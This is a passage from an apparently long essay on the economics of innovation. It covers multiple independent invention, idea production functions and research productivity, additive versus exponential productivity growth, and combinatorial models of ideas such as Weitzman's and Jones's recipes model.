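The population's age structure made a good test because factors outside the drug industry determined it almost entirely. Most markets grow partly because earlier technology has made people richer. In those markets, the response to market size is part of an economic feedback loop, and innovations that look parallel over a few years may be helping one another's markets grow over several decades.

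### When researchers stop sharing knowledge

The effect of shared knowledge is hard to isolate because published knowledge usually reaches everyone, leaving no comparison group. The First World War was an exception, because scientists on opposite sides largely lost contact. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a study of this break by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018). Enemy journals arrived more than a year late, and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent relative to their pre-war share.

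The study also compared the titles of scientific papers. Before 1914, an American paper's title was about as similar to the closest titles from Germany and its allies as to the closest other American titles. During the war, the two sides' titles became less similar every year. Some of this change may have come from governments wanting different things from their scientists. But if prices and practical needs were enough to keep researchers working on the same problems, losing contact with each other shouldn't have mattered so much.

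### How often people make the same invention

*Multiple invention* occurs when two or more people independently make the same invention at about the same time. Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed* notes that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of multiple invention and discovery in 1922. The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 by 1961, and he pointed out that people had been rediscovering the phenomenon itself since at least the early nineteenth century.

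Lists like these show that multiple invention happens, but not how often, because nobody counted the inventions that had only one inventor. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* goes further, claiming that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies found that two or more independent teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied in a 2011 critique that Lemley's historical examples were not near-simultaneous.

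Whether two inventions count as nearly simultaneous depends a lot on how long a gap is allowed and on what counts as the same invention. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran their first jet engines in 1937, which most people would call simultaneous. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs filed its own, but he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one from the materials then available.

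Potter tried to estimate how often inventions are made independently by taking a list of about 190 historically important inventions from between 1800 and 1970 and looking for other inventors of each. In 105 cases someone else had described a workable version, made a serious attempt or succeeded. Counting only successes and near-successes leaves 72 cases, or 38 per cent. Potter tried to exclude copies, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, which Hancock apparently began to develop after studying one of Charles Goodyear's samples. Some of these decisions were hard to make from the historical record, so the count is approximate.

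Simultaneous discovery is far less common in less famous work. Clancy estimates that it affects about 2 to 3 per cent of scientific papers. Between 1998 and 2014 the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, or about 0.02 per cent of the patents from a comparable period. These disputes include only inventors who applied for patents on substantially the same thing, not people who gave up when they heard that someone else had succeeded. But that omission alone can't explain the difference from Potter's 38 per cent. Potter's list contains only inventions that turned out to be important, and important problems attract more people.

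### How many multiples chance would produce

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, compared discoveries to apples on a tree. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. Several hands will land on some apples and none on others. If μ (mu) is the average number of people who succeed in making each possible discovery, the Poisson formula gives the probability that exactly *k* people make it:

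*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−μ) × μ^*k* / *k*!

If possible discoveries have an average of one discoverer each, the Poisson distribution gives 36.8 per cent with no discoverer, 36.8 per cent with one, and 26.4 per cent with two or more. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later used the same model to argue that chance could account for the historical pattern of independent multiple discoveries.

Historians can see only the 63 per cent of possible discoveries that somebody made. Of these, 42 per cent would be multiples, close to Potter's 38 per cent. Potter's figure fits an average of about 0.9 successes per possible discovery. If 2.5 per cent of discoveries were multiples, the middle of Clancy's range for scientific papers, the average would be only 0.05, and 95 per cent of possible discoveries would never be made.

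Neither calculation should be taken literally, because inventors choose problems that look important and often stop when someone publishes a solution. Suppose half of all possible discoveries are made an average of two times each and the other half are never made. The overall average is still one, but now nobody makes 57 per cent of the discoveries, while 69 per cent of those that people do make are multiples. A high rate of multiples is therefore compatible with many missed discoveries, and it doesn't show that any particular invention was inevitable.

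### Replaceable inventors and necessary technologies

When people independently invent the same thing, that is good evidence that each of them was replaceable. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both applied for patents on integrated circuits in 1959. If Kilby had chosen another career, engineers would probably still have had integrated circuits at about the same time.

Kilby and Noyce invented their integrated circuits in parallel, but the transistor enabled both inventions. An integrated circuit combines transistors and other components on one piece of semiconductor, and both men relied on what engineers had learned about transistors in the previous decade. If the transistor had come twenty years later, their circuits would probably have been late too.

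The same new technology can therefore lead to a set of multiples. Lilienfeld had the idea for a transistor before the materials needed to make it work existed. Once the materials and methods for an invention are available, many people can see what to do with them, and several may succeed within a few years.

Feedback loops can also occur when several people independently invent the same thing. The loop between chips and chip-design software doesn't depend on whether Kilby, Noyce or someone else made the first chip, and it is less likely to stop if several people could make each advance.

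## When a feedback loop sustains growth and when it fades

Chips and chip-design software can keep improving each other indefinitely while the percentage gain shrinks every year. Whether the gains shrink depends on how much existing knowledge helps people add to it. Economists worked out the exact condition while trying to explain why whole economies keep growing.

In Solow's 1956 growth model, investment alone can't raise living standards forever, because each additional machine per worker adds less output than the one before. Eventually a country's savings are only enough to pay for replacing worn-out machines and equipping new workers, and output per person stops rising unless technology improves. Solow assumed that technology improves at a constant rate but didn't model why. Theories of *endogenous growth* try to explain this improvement. Romer defines growth as endogenous when it results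 from the workings of the economy rather than from forces outside it.

Some of these theories still attribute growth to capital accumulation and assume that the returns to capital never fall too far. Grossman and Helpman (1993), in *Endogenous Innovation in the Theory of Growth*, found this implausible because limited land, natural resources and labour would hold back an economy that kept making the same goods by the same methods. They preferred the models of Romer (1990) and of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt (1992), in which technology improves because firms pay for research in the hope of profit.

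In Romer's model, a firm pays to design a new kind of capital good, and a patent lets it charge enough to recover the cost. Rivals can't copy the good, but their researchers can study the design, so it adds to the knowledge that everyone draws on. In Aghion and Howitt's model, a firm designs a better version of an existing product and profits from controlling the market until somebody improves on that version. The prospect of this profit encourages firms to do research, but they do less if they expect to lose it soon.

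Grossman and Helpman argued that research could drive a whole economy, even though business research and development (R&D) came to only about 2 per cent of industry's output in the OECD countries when they wrote. They said the official figures leave out much of the learning in factories. Knowledge also accumulates, whereas perhaps three-quarters of private spending on machinery and equipment only replaces what has worn out.

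### The idea production function

The *idea production function* gives the flow of new ideas:

*A*′ = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, *A*′ is the amount that researchers add to it in a year, *L* is research effort, and *δ* (delta) is a constant. The exponent *λ* (lambda) is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to research effort. With a *λ* of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces only about 41 per cent more new ideas, perhaps because some researchers duplicate one another's work.

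The exponent *φ* (phi) is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to the existing stock of ideas. It is positive if earlier discoveries mostly help researchers, as a better microscope would, and negative if their main effect is to leave only harder ones to find.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of ideas, *g*:

*g* = *A*′ / *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(*φ* − 1)

When research effort is fixed, only *A* changes. If φ is below 1, the exponent on *A* is negative and the growth rate falls as ideas accumulate. If φ is exactly 1, *A* drops out of the formula and the growth rate is constant. If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises as ideas accumulate, and the acceleration is self-sustaining. Each case in the table starts with an index of 100 and a growth rate of 2 per cent.

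| φ | Index after 50 years | Growth rate then | Index after 100 years | Growth rate then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 159 | 0.5% | 191 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 200 | 1.0% | 300 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 225 | 1.3% | 400 | 1.0% |
| 1 | about 270 | 2.0% | about 730 | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 400 | 4.0% | no finite value | none |

When φ is 0.5, growth fades even though the feedback is positive. Researchers become more productive, adding 2 points a year to the index at the start and 4 points a year a century later. But the index has quadrupled by then, so its annual growth has fallen from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

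Only a φ of exactly 1 gives constant growth, which is why Cunningham and colleagues call that case a knife-edge. But when φ is slightly below 1, growth fades so slowly that it would look self-sustaining over a person's lifetime. The growth rate takes 1/(β*g*) years to halve, where β (beta) is 1 − φ and *g* is the starting rate. A starting rate of 2 per cent takes about 17 years to halve when φ is −2, but 500 years when φ is 0.9.

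Romer's 1990 model sets both λ and φ to 1, so a subsidy that permanently doubled the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. Romer recognised that crowding out was possible, but saw no sign in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing.

### Steady growth from a growing research workforce

In 1995 Jones pointed out that the number of researchers in the United States had risen a great deal while the growth rate had not. His alternative keeps the idea production function but lets φ be less than 1.

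Suppose research effort grows at a rate *n*. The growth rate of ideas depends on *L*^*λ* divided by *A*^*β*, so it stays constant only if both grow equally fast. The first grows at λ*n* and the second at β*g*. Setting them equal gives

*g* = λ*n* / β = λ*n* / (1 − φ)

The economy moves towards this rate over time. If ideas are growing faster than this rate, *A*^*β* grows faster than *L*^*λ* and growth slows. If they are growing more slowly, *L*^*λ* grows faster than *A*^*β* and growth picks up.

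If λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, ideas grow 2 per cent a year when research effort grows 1 per cent a year. If φ is −1 instead, research effort has to grow 4 per cent a year for ideas to grow at the same rate. In both cases, the long-run growth rate of ideas is zero if research effort stops growing.

Two countries with the same record of steady growth can therefore have very different futures. Suppose both have long grown 2 per cent a year. The first has a φ of 1 and a constant number of researchers. The second has a φ of −1 and a research workforce that has grown 4 per cent a year. If that workforce stops growing, the second country's economic growth slows to 1 per cent a year after 25 years and 0.5 per cent after 75, while the first country continues to grow at 2 per cent.

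Economists call Jones's version *semi-endogenous*. Growth still comes from research that people choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers can grow. That ultimately depends on population growth, which the basic model takes as given. Permanently doubling the share of people doing research raises growth only for a while, though it leaves the country permanently richer than it would have been. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the doubling eventually makes the stock of ideas 26 per cent larger.

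Growth can stay above its long-run rate for a very long time. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) considers an economy that is growing at 2 per cent but has a long-run rate of 1 per cent. Growth takes 14 years to fall halfway to the lower rate if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2.

Better researchers could in principle take the place of more researchers, but schooling raises a person's productivity only by a limited amount. If each year of education adds 5 per cent, 20 years makes a researcher about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none, and 20 years will do the same for the next generation. For researchers' quality to grow exponentially, a child whose parents had twice as much knowledge and skill would have to learn twice as much in an hour of school. Robert Lucas's 1988 growth model assumes this, but Jones sees essentially no evidence for it.

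Jones's theory also relies on a knife-edge assumption, because population grows exponentially only if its increase is exactly proportional to its current size. Jones defends this assumption by arguing that people, like dividing cells, reproduce in proportion to their numbers, whereas nothing comparable makes new ideas arise in proportion to existing ones.

### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

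The two theories make different predictions about research productivity (growth per unit of research effort), which should be constant if φ and λ are both 1. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this on the whole American economy and on a range of separate technologies in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020).

For the whole economy, they used total factor productivity growth as the output of research. To measure the input, they divided spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers, which estimates how many such workers the money could hire. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold and research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, because slower productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of 2.

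Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That pace, about 35 per cent a year, held for nearly half a century, but by the end the semiconductor industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers to achieve a doubling as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell by about 5 per cent a year in improving seed yields, and at a similar rate in reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85 per cent of the publicly traded firms sampled.

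Ideas for improving chips were running out unusually slowly once one allows for how far chips advanced, despite the 18-fold rise in research effort. When growth is steady, Jones's formula rearranges to β = λ*n*/*g*. Chip research effort grew about 6.8 per cent a year (*n*) and chip density about 35 per cent (*g*), so β is about 0.2 if λ is 1. Jones gives values for other cases, and 2^*β* is the factor by which research effort must rise to keep the same growth rate after productivity doubles.

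| Case | β | φ | Research effort needed after productivity doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.15 times |
| US economy | about 3 | about −2 | about 8 times |
| Corn and soybeans | about 6 to 7 | about −5 to −6 | 64 to 128 times |

Chip researchers needed only about 15 per cent more effort after each doubling of chip density, but density doubled about twenty times. A β of 0.2 implies that the growth rate of density would have halved in about 14 years if the research workforce had stayed at its early-1970s size.

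A φ of 0.8 is strong positive feedback. Twenty doublings multiply density about a million times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each researcher at the end of the period was adding more than 50,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as one at the start. Ideas were "harder to find" only in the sense that a given *percentage* improvement took more work. Bloom and colleagues count ideas in percentages throughout, and they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

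These estimates of β are uncertain because the calculation counts anything that lowers growth per researcher as an effect of the stock of ideas. Researchers may instead be duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a 23-fold increase in researchers by itself lowers research productivity nearly fivefold, and the estimate of β for the American economy drops from 3 to 1.5. Researchers may also lack equipment. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated that American researchers can't easily do without research capital, and they attribute the fall in research productivity to a shortage of it rather than to ideas becoming harder to find. The average researcher may also have become less suited to the job as the profession expanded. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) showed that this can lower measured research productivity, but only while the expansion lasts.

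None of these alternatives alone can reconcile a φ of 1 with the evidence. With λ at 0.5 and φ at 1, the 23-fold increase should still have raised the growth rate nearly fivefold, but it didn't rise at all.

### How much past growth was temporary

If ideas alone grow at λ*n*/β in the long run, and research effort ultimately grows with the population, American growth of 2 per cent a year looks too fast. Jones explains the gap by breaking down growth in output per person since the 1950s by source.

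| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of workers and other resources | 0.3 |
| Larger share of workers doing research | 0.7 |
| Growing workforce, and so more researchers | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Only the last of these can go on forever. Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, just under a year per decade, and each extra year raises output per worker by around 5 to 7 per cent. Since the 1990s, the shares of young Americans finishing high school and college have been roughly level. The share of the population in work rose from around 55 to 62 per cent, mostly because more women took jobs. The economy also made better use of talent as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) describes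 these gains as "inherently temporary" and estimates that without them growth would eventually fall to about 0.3 per cent a year.

Jones calls the division of the research contribution a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Ideas contributed about 1 percentage point of growth a year, which Jones split by assuming that the long-run elasticity of ideas to research effort, λ/β, equals one-third. The workforce grew about 1 per cent a year, so it accounts for a third of a point, and the rising research share accounts for the rest. With an elasticity of one-half, the workforce would account for half a point and the long-run growth rate would be 0.5 per cent. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), an earlier version of the exercise by John Fernald and Jones, put the elasticity at 0.38 by dividing 1.61 per cent growth in ideas by 4.2 per cent growth in research effort. Jones acknowledges that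 the figure for better allocation is also a guess, since some studies of manufacturing find that allocation got worse.

Temporary sources of growth can last for generations. If one worker in a hundred does research and that share grows 2 per cent a year, it takes more than a century to reach one in ten. The accounting therefore doesn't imply that a slump is imminent. But it is evidence against treating steady 2 per cent economic growth as the natural rate of a self-sustaining loop, because more than 80 per cent of that growth came from changes that can't continue indefinitely.

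### Spreading researchers over more products

In the late 1990s, before Bloom and colleagues made their measurements, Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young and others defended fully endogenous growth against Jones's 1995 argument. They proposed that a larger economy makes more kinds of product, and that research on one kind often does little to improve the others.

Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers spread evenly across 100 products, and that ten researchers can improve a product by 2 per cent a year for ever. The country grows until it has 23,000 researchers and 2,300 products. Each product still has ten researchers and still improves by 2 per cent a year. Total research effort has risen 23-fold and growth hasn't changed, even though ideas haven't become harder to find. A subsidy that put eleven researchers on every product would raise growth permanently, as in Romer's model.

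The dilution theory explains the national figures as well as Jones's does, provided that the number of products keeps pace with the number of researchers. Telling the two apart requires looking at individual product lines, where the dilution theory predicts constant research productivity. Testing this prediction was a main reason for the case studies of chips, crops and medicine, and Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling almost everywhere they looked.

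Even if each product line runs into diminishing returns, people could sustain growth by starting new ones, as they did when they moved from steam to electricity and then to semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues address this possibility with an extreme case in which existing products can't improve and all growth comes from new ones. In that case, the national figures are the right test, and they show the 41-fold decline.

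That deals with either extreme better than with a mixture of the two. If research productivity falls in old lines but starts high in new ones, and researchers spread themselves over a growing number of both, average productivity per line might hold steady even though it declines in every long-established line. Corn, wheat and computer chips are all long-established lines. The figures for firms are less open to this objection, because a firm can move to new products, but they cover only publicly traded companies. The evidence makes the dilution theory considerably less attractive but doesn't quite rule it out.

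### Patents, rivals and markets

More recent critics accept that growth per researcher has fallen but dispute that this is because ideas are harder to find. For research spending to raise national productivity, someone has to have an idea, and then firms have to put it to use. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, measured these two steps separately, using census records covering American private firms from 1977 to 2021 and patents as a proxy for ideas.

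The first step seems to have held up well. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. For publicly traded firms alone, which many earlier studies relied on, the ratio ended slightly below where it began. A 10 per cent increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.5 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 4.6 per cent more at the end. The extra patents don't appear to be merely minor ones. Breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, also ended the period higher per research dollar, after a surge and a fall around the computer and internet boom.

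The second step did not weaken either. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link was strongest in the most recent years. But the growth that firms had in common, controlling for their patents, size and age, declined after the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas.

These results are hard to reconcile with a φ of −2, which implies that each researcher adds less and less to the stock of ideas even in absolute terms, but they don't establish a φ of 1. If each patent adds one unit to the stock, a φ of 1 requires patents per research dollar to rise as fast as the stock does. Suppose λ is 1 and patents per dollar rose 1.5-fold. Then φ is about 0.58 if the stock doubled over the period and about 0.29 if it quadrupled, and the loop fades in both cases. If λ is 0.5 instead, φ is about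 1.35 if the stock doubled and about 0.7 if it quadrupled, so the patent counts don't show whether φ is above or below 1.

Alternatively, each patent might represent a fixed percentage improvement, as in Aghion and Howitt's model. Research productivity would then be patents per research dollar, and it would have risen. Research spending also nearly tripled over the same period, so the economy should have been growing about four times as fast by the end. Either the typical patent came to add less to growth, or something else greatly slowed growth.

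Fort and colleagues' breakdown of sales growth among patenting firms points towards the former. Growth in patents predicts between 1 and 4 percentage points of sales growth in each five-year period, with no upward trend, even though research spending rose so much. Each research dollar therefore produced less growth from ideas, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues meant. But the breakdown leaves out what firms gain from other firms' patents, and its growth measure forces a firm's patent growth rate down after its first patent. Fort and colleagues also warn that many ideas never become patents, and that those might be the ones getting harder to find.

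Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) argue in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that if research productivity in firms were falling by 8 to 10 per cent a year, managers should have noticed and cut research spending, yet it has kept growing. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a growing market can make an improvement worth pursuing even when it requires more spending on research.

Ando and colleagues found that the extra revenue from an additional dollar of research capital roughly doubled in American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. Falling interest rates and falling taxes on research would have lowered this return, so they conclude that firms must be demanding higher returns because their innovations become obsolete sooner. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, came out in 1979 and soon had more than 18 rivals. In 1983 Lotus introduced the program that replaced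 it as market leader. If more of each firm's gain comes at a rival's expense, the return on research can rise for individual firms without national productivity growing any faster.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* blames markets instead. It cites research on American firms in which the average firm's productivity kept growing at its earlier pace, but less productive firms gained market share, which held back national productivity. Similarly, yields would stagnate if breeders produced better seed every year but farmers didn't buy it.

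Weaker competition could well explain part of the slowdown in growth in recent decades. It can't explain much of the 41-fold fall in research productivity since the 1930s, because slower growth accounts for less than a factor of 2 of that fall. If competition recovered completely and growth returned to the rate of its best decades, the United States would still be using about 23 times as much research effort as in the 1930s to grow at about the same rate.

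## Whether new ideas add, multiply or combine

Bloom and colleagues counted ideas in percentages, which treats each idea as multiplying what already exists. Better seed that raises yields by 5 per cent, for example, adds more grain on a productive farm than on a poor one. But an idea might add the same amount whatever the level of technology, or be valuable mainly because people can combine it with other ideas.

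### Constant gains instead of constant percentages

Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that total factor productivity rises by roughly the same amount every year. On an index that starts at 100 in 1947, American productivity has gained about 2.45 points a year. That was 2.45 per cent growth at first, but by the late 1980s the index had doubled and the same gain was only about 1.2 per cent. Economists who expected a constant percentage saw this as a slowdown, but Philippon thinks growth was never exponential.

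Philippon fitted both models to productivity from 1947 to 1983 and projected them to 2019. They fitted the first period about equally well, so a forecaster in 1983 would have had little reason to prefer one. After 1983, productivity stayed fairly close to the straight line and fell well below the exponential curve.

Philippon also tested the additive and exponential models on 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, estimating the recent trend in each year and using it to forecast ten years ahead. The additive forecasts were more accurate in every country. The exponential model's errors were 30 to 60 per cent larger on average, depending on the period. Fast-growing economies provide the clearest test because the two models' forecasts diverge sooner. Taiwan's productivity rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017 in an almost straight line.

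Living standards can still rise by larger amounts each year, because better technology makes it worth investing in more capital. If capital receives a third of income, long-run output per hour is proportional to productivity raised to the power 1.5. When productivity rises from 100 to 200 to 300, output per hour rises from 100 to 283 to 520. The second gain is larger than the first, but the growth rate keeps falling towards zero.

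Academics sometimes defend exponential growth by pointing out that microscopes help medical researchers find new drugs, but Philippon argues that the help runs only one way, from microscopes to drugs. The exponential and additive models give very different results over long periods. By Philippon's estimate, if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, output per hour would now be twice as high under exponential growth but only about 15 per cent higher under additive growth. Philippon considers a doubling implausible, although this is a judgement rather than a test result.

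### Where the straight lines bend

If American productivity had always risen by the same amount each year as it did in the decades after 1890, it would have been zero in 1831. Yearly gains must therefore have been smaller at some earlier time, and Philippon finds that they increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The British figures are less reliable, because Philippon had to infer productivity from income per person by assuming that hours of work per person and capital's share of income stayed constant.

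| Period | Yearly gain (1890 = 100) | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1650–1830 | 0.14 points | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| Britain, 1830–1914 | 0.58 points | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| United States, 1890–1933 | 1.7 points | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| United States, 1933–2019 | 5.7 points | 3.3% | under 1% |

The growth rate fell within each period, but the breaks in 1830 and the 1930s each made the yearly gain three to four times as large. Philippon located these breaks with hindsight, and notes that a forecaster in 1830 would not have recognised the new trend until about 1850. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can also come close to an exponential curve. Philippon's model of the very long run combines linear and exponential growth. The yearly gain stays the same in most years, but each year there is a 0.5 to 1 per cent chance that a new era begins,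 with a yearly gain proportional to the level of technology at its start. This implies a chance of about 22 to 40 per cent that at least one new era begins in the next 50 years. The additive model is therefore more reliable for the next decade than for the next century.

The result also depends heavily on recent data. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) began by giving the exponential model a 90 per cent probability, then revised it according to how well each model forecast American productivity ten years ahead. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not the growth theorist Charles Jones.) Data up to 1960 did not settle the question, and the figures Solow had in 1957 would hardly have changed the probabilities. By 2022, when the data end, almost all the probability was on the additive model. The additive model also forecast better in 22 of the 23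 countries. The exception is given as Ireland in the text but appears as Greece in the results table. The evidence from China was ambiguous.

Callum Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject a path between growth by a constant percentage and growth by a constant amount, in which gains grow but less than in proportion to the level already reached. Their tests are strong evidence against a constant percentage and weaker evidence for a constant amount.

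How straight the line is depends on how productivity is measured. Philippon counts the effect of better education as part of productivity. Without that effect, the yearly gains seem to shrink slightly over time, though the trend is too weak to be sure of. If schooling can't keep rising as it did in the twentieth century, future gains could be smaller even on Philippon's measure.

Economists also have two conventions for measuring technology. One treats it as making both labour and capital more productive, the other as making only labour more productive. A straight line under the first convention becomes the 100, 283, 520 path under the second. That path curves upwards, but an exponential path that also rose from 100 to 283 would then have reached about 800. Switching conventions can therefore turn a straight line into an upward curve without making the percentage growth rate constant.

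Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, so if yearly gains have been constant, each unit of effort would now add about a twenty-third as much. That implies a φ of about −2 if λ is 1, close to Charles Jones's estimate. Callum Jones and colleagues suggest a φ close to zero, but that would fit constant gains only if research effort had also been roughly constant or had made little difference.

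### When ideas become ingredients

Philippon suggests that a new era may begin when people discover something, such as electricity, that works well with a large share of existing technologies. An electric motor can go into a lathe, a lift or a refrigerator. If most inventions can become parts of other inventions, the number of possible inventions grows much faster than the number of existing ones.

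Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled growth as the result of combining existing ideas, and compared researchers to plant breeders who cross existing varieties to get new ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, gives the example of a society that starts with 100 ideas, where 1 per cent of pairs lead to a useful new idea. The 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, and testing every pair yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, which yield 61 more. The stock of ideas grows by 49, 41 and 52 per cent in the first three rounds, which looks roughly exponential, but it grows nearly tenfold in the sixth.

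Testing then becomes the constraint. If each test costs $1 million, the entire American economy of 2020, at $21 trillion, could pay for 21 million tests a year, enough for the 1.6 million untried pairs in the sixth round but not for the 150 million or so in the seventh. From then on, growth depends on how much people can spend on testing. If a fixed share of tests succeed, and each success brings in enough income to pay for a fixed number of further tests, this economic feedback loop produces exponential growth. Having more untested pairs does not speed it up.

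Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by the ability to generate new ideas than by the ability to process them into usable form. The growth rate stays constant only if the success rate and cost of testing new combinations stay constant. Growth can stop if later combinations are harder to develop, or accelerate without limit if they get easier.

### A takeoff after a long quiet period

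Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, used combinations to explain why incomes changed little for thousands of years and then shot up in the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people tinker with one good or combine up to four, and occasionally end up with something better. If *M* is the number of kinds of goods, the number added in each period is

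*P* × (*α*₁*C*₁ + *α*₂*C*₂ + *α*₃*C*₃ + *α*₄*C*₄)

where *C*₁ to *C*₄ are the numbers of ways to choose one, two, three or four goods out of *M*. *P* times the matching *α* is the chance that any one choice leads to a valuable new good, and it is smaller for larger combinations.

Doubling the number of goods from 50 to 100 raises the number of pairs from 1,225 to 4,950 and the number of sets of four from 230,300 to about 3.9 million, a 17-fold increase. Once *M*, the number of goods, is large, the gain in each period is roughly proportional to its fourth power, so growth is even more explosive than on a hyperbolic path where the gain is proportional to the square. The number of goods can therefore stay almost flat for a very long time and then explode, even if the chance of success never changes. Koppl and colleagues conclude that takeoff was certain to happen eventually and needed no special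 cultural or institutional cause.

The model's parameters were chosen to fit world output since the year 1, and the simulated path has the same shape as actual output. But the simulation also uses actual population figures as an input, and population has much the same shape as output, so the fit is weaker evidence for the model than it looks.

In *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, Diamond (2026) criticises a later version of the model as curve-fitting that ignores the choices of inventors and entrepreneurs. Diamond argues that bad enough institutions could reduce the chance of success to zero, so that takeoff would never come. Koppl and colleagues accept that rulers who seize other people's inventions lower *P*, but say that even a very low *P* leads to takeoff in the end. Even if takeoff was inevitable, institutions could easily have determined when it came, because the waiting time is roughly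 inversely proportional to *P*. If takeoff took 200,000 years, a *P* just 1 per cent lower would have postponed it by about 2,000 years.

The model also has nothing to stop the acceleration once it starts, whereas American growth has been steady for 150 years. Weitzman's testing costs are one possible limit. Another is that good combinations may be extremely rare.

### Why a million recipes may be only twice as good as a thousand

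*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) treats technologies as recipes. A recipe can include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, so there are 2^*N* possible recipes. Ten ingredients give 1,024, and twenty give 1,048,576. When Paul Romer presented calculations like this at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations would be bad ones, like chicken ice cream.

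Bad recipes do no harm if people use only the best one. Suppose the share of recipes with a quality above *x* is *e*^(−*x*), which statisticians call an exponential tail. Each extra unit of quality then makes a recipe about 2.7 times rarer. The best of *K* recipes will typically be near the level that only one recipe in *K* exceeds:

*K* × *e*^(−*x*) = 1, so *x* = ln *K* = *N* × ln 2, or about 0.69*N*

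With ten ingredients the best recipe has a quality of about 7, and with twenty about 14. Twenty ingredients make a thousand times as many recipes as ten, but the best is only twice as good. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes and adds 0.69 to the quality of the best.

If people add one ingredient a year, the number of recipes grows exponentially, but technology improves by a constant amount each year, as in Philippon's model. If the number of ingredients grows 2 per cent a year, technology also grows 2 per cent a year. In Jones's model, sustaining that growth requires a growing research workforce because φ is below 1, so growth isn't self-sustaining even with a practically endless supply of combinations.

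The outcome is very sensitive to how quickly better recipes become rarer. The table applies the same one-in-*K* rule to five standard distributions, ordered from thinnest tail to thickest. The units differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Distribution of quality | Best of 1,024 | Best of 1,048,576 | Progress if ingredients grow at a constant percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
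| Gompertz | 2.1 | 2.7 | Constant amount |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | Constant percentage |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.9 | Constant percentage |
| Lognormal | 22 | 117 | Rising percentage |
| Pareto (share above *x* is 1/*x*²) | 32 | 1,024 | Rising percentage |

Patents provide some indirect evidence about the tail. With a Pareto tail, each new best recipe improves on the last by a sizeable percentage, so a constant flow of valuable ideas is enough for steady growth. Samuel Kortum proposed this in 1997. The patent record seemed to fit at the time, since American inventors had received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. With a thin tail, each improvement is small relative to what already exists, so steady growth requires more and more of them. American inventors received 186,000 patents in 2019, and breakthrough patents rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century.

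Jones thinks these figures favour thin tails, but concedes that changes in patent law may have inflated the totals. That objection applies less to breakthrough patents, but their number rose about eightfold between 1980 and 2002 with no comparable change in economic growth.

### How fast people can test combinations

A twenty-first ingredient creates another million recipes, and Jones's model assumes that researchers can evaluate all of them. Jones suggests that people may dismiss the chicken ice cream at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that if testing each recipe required resources, the number tested could grow only as fast as those resources, which grow exponentially at best. Growth would then slow, and with an exponential tail it would become additive.

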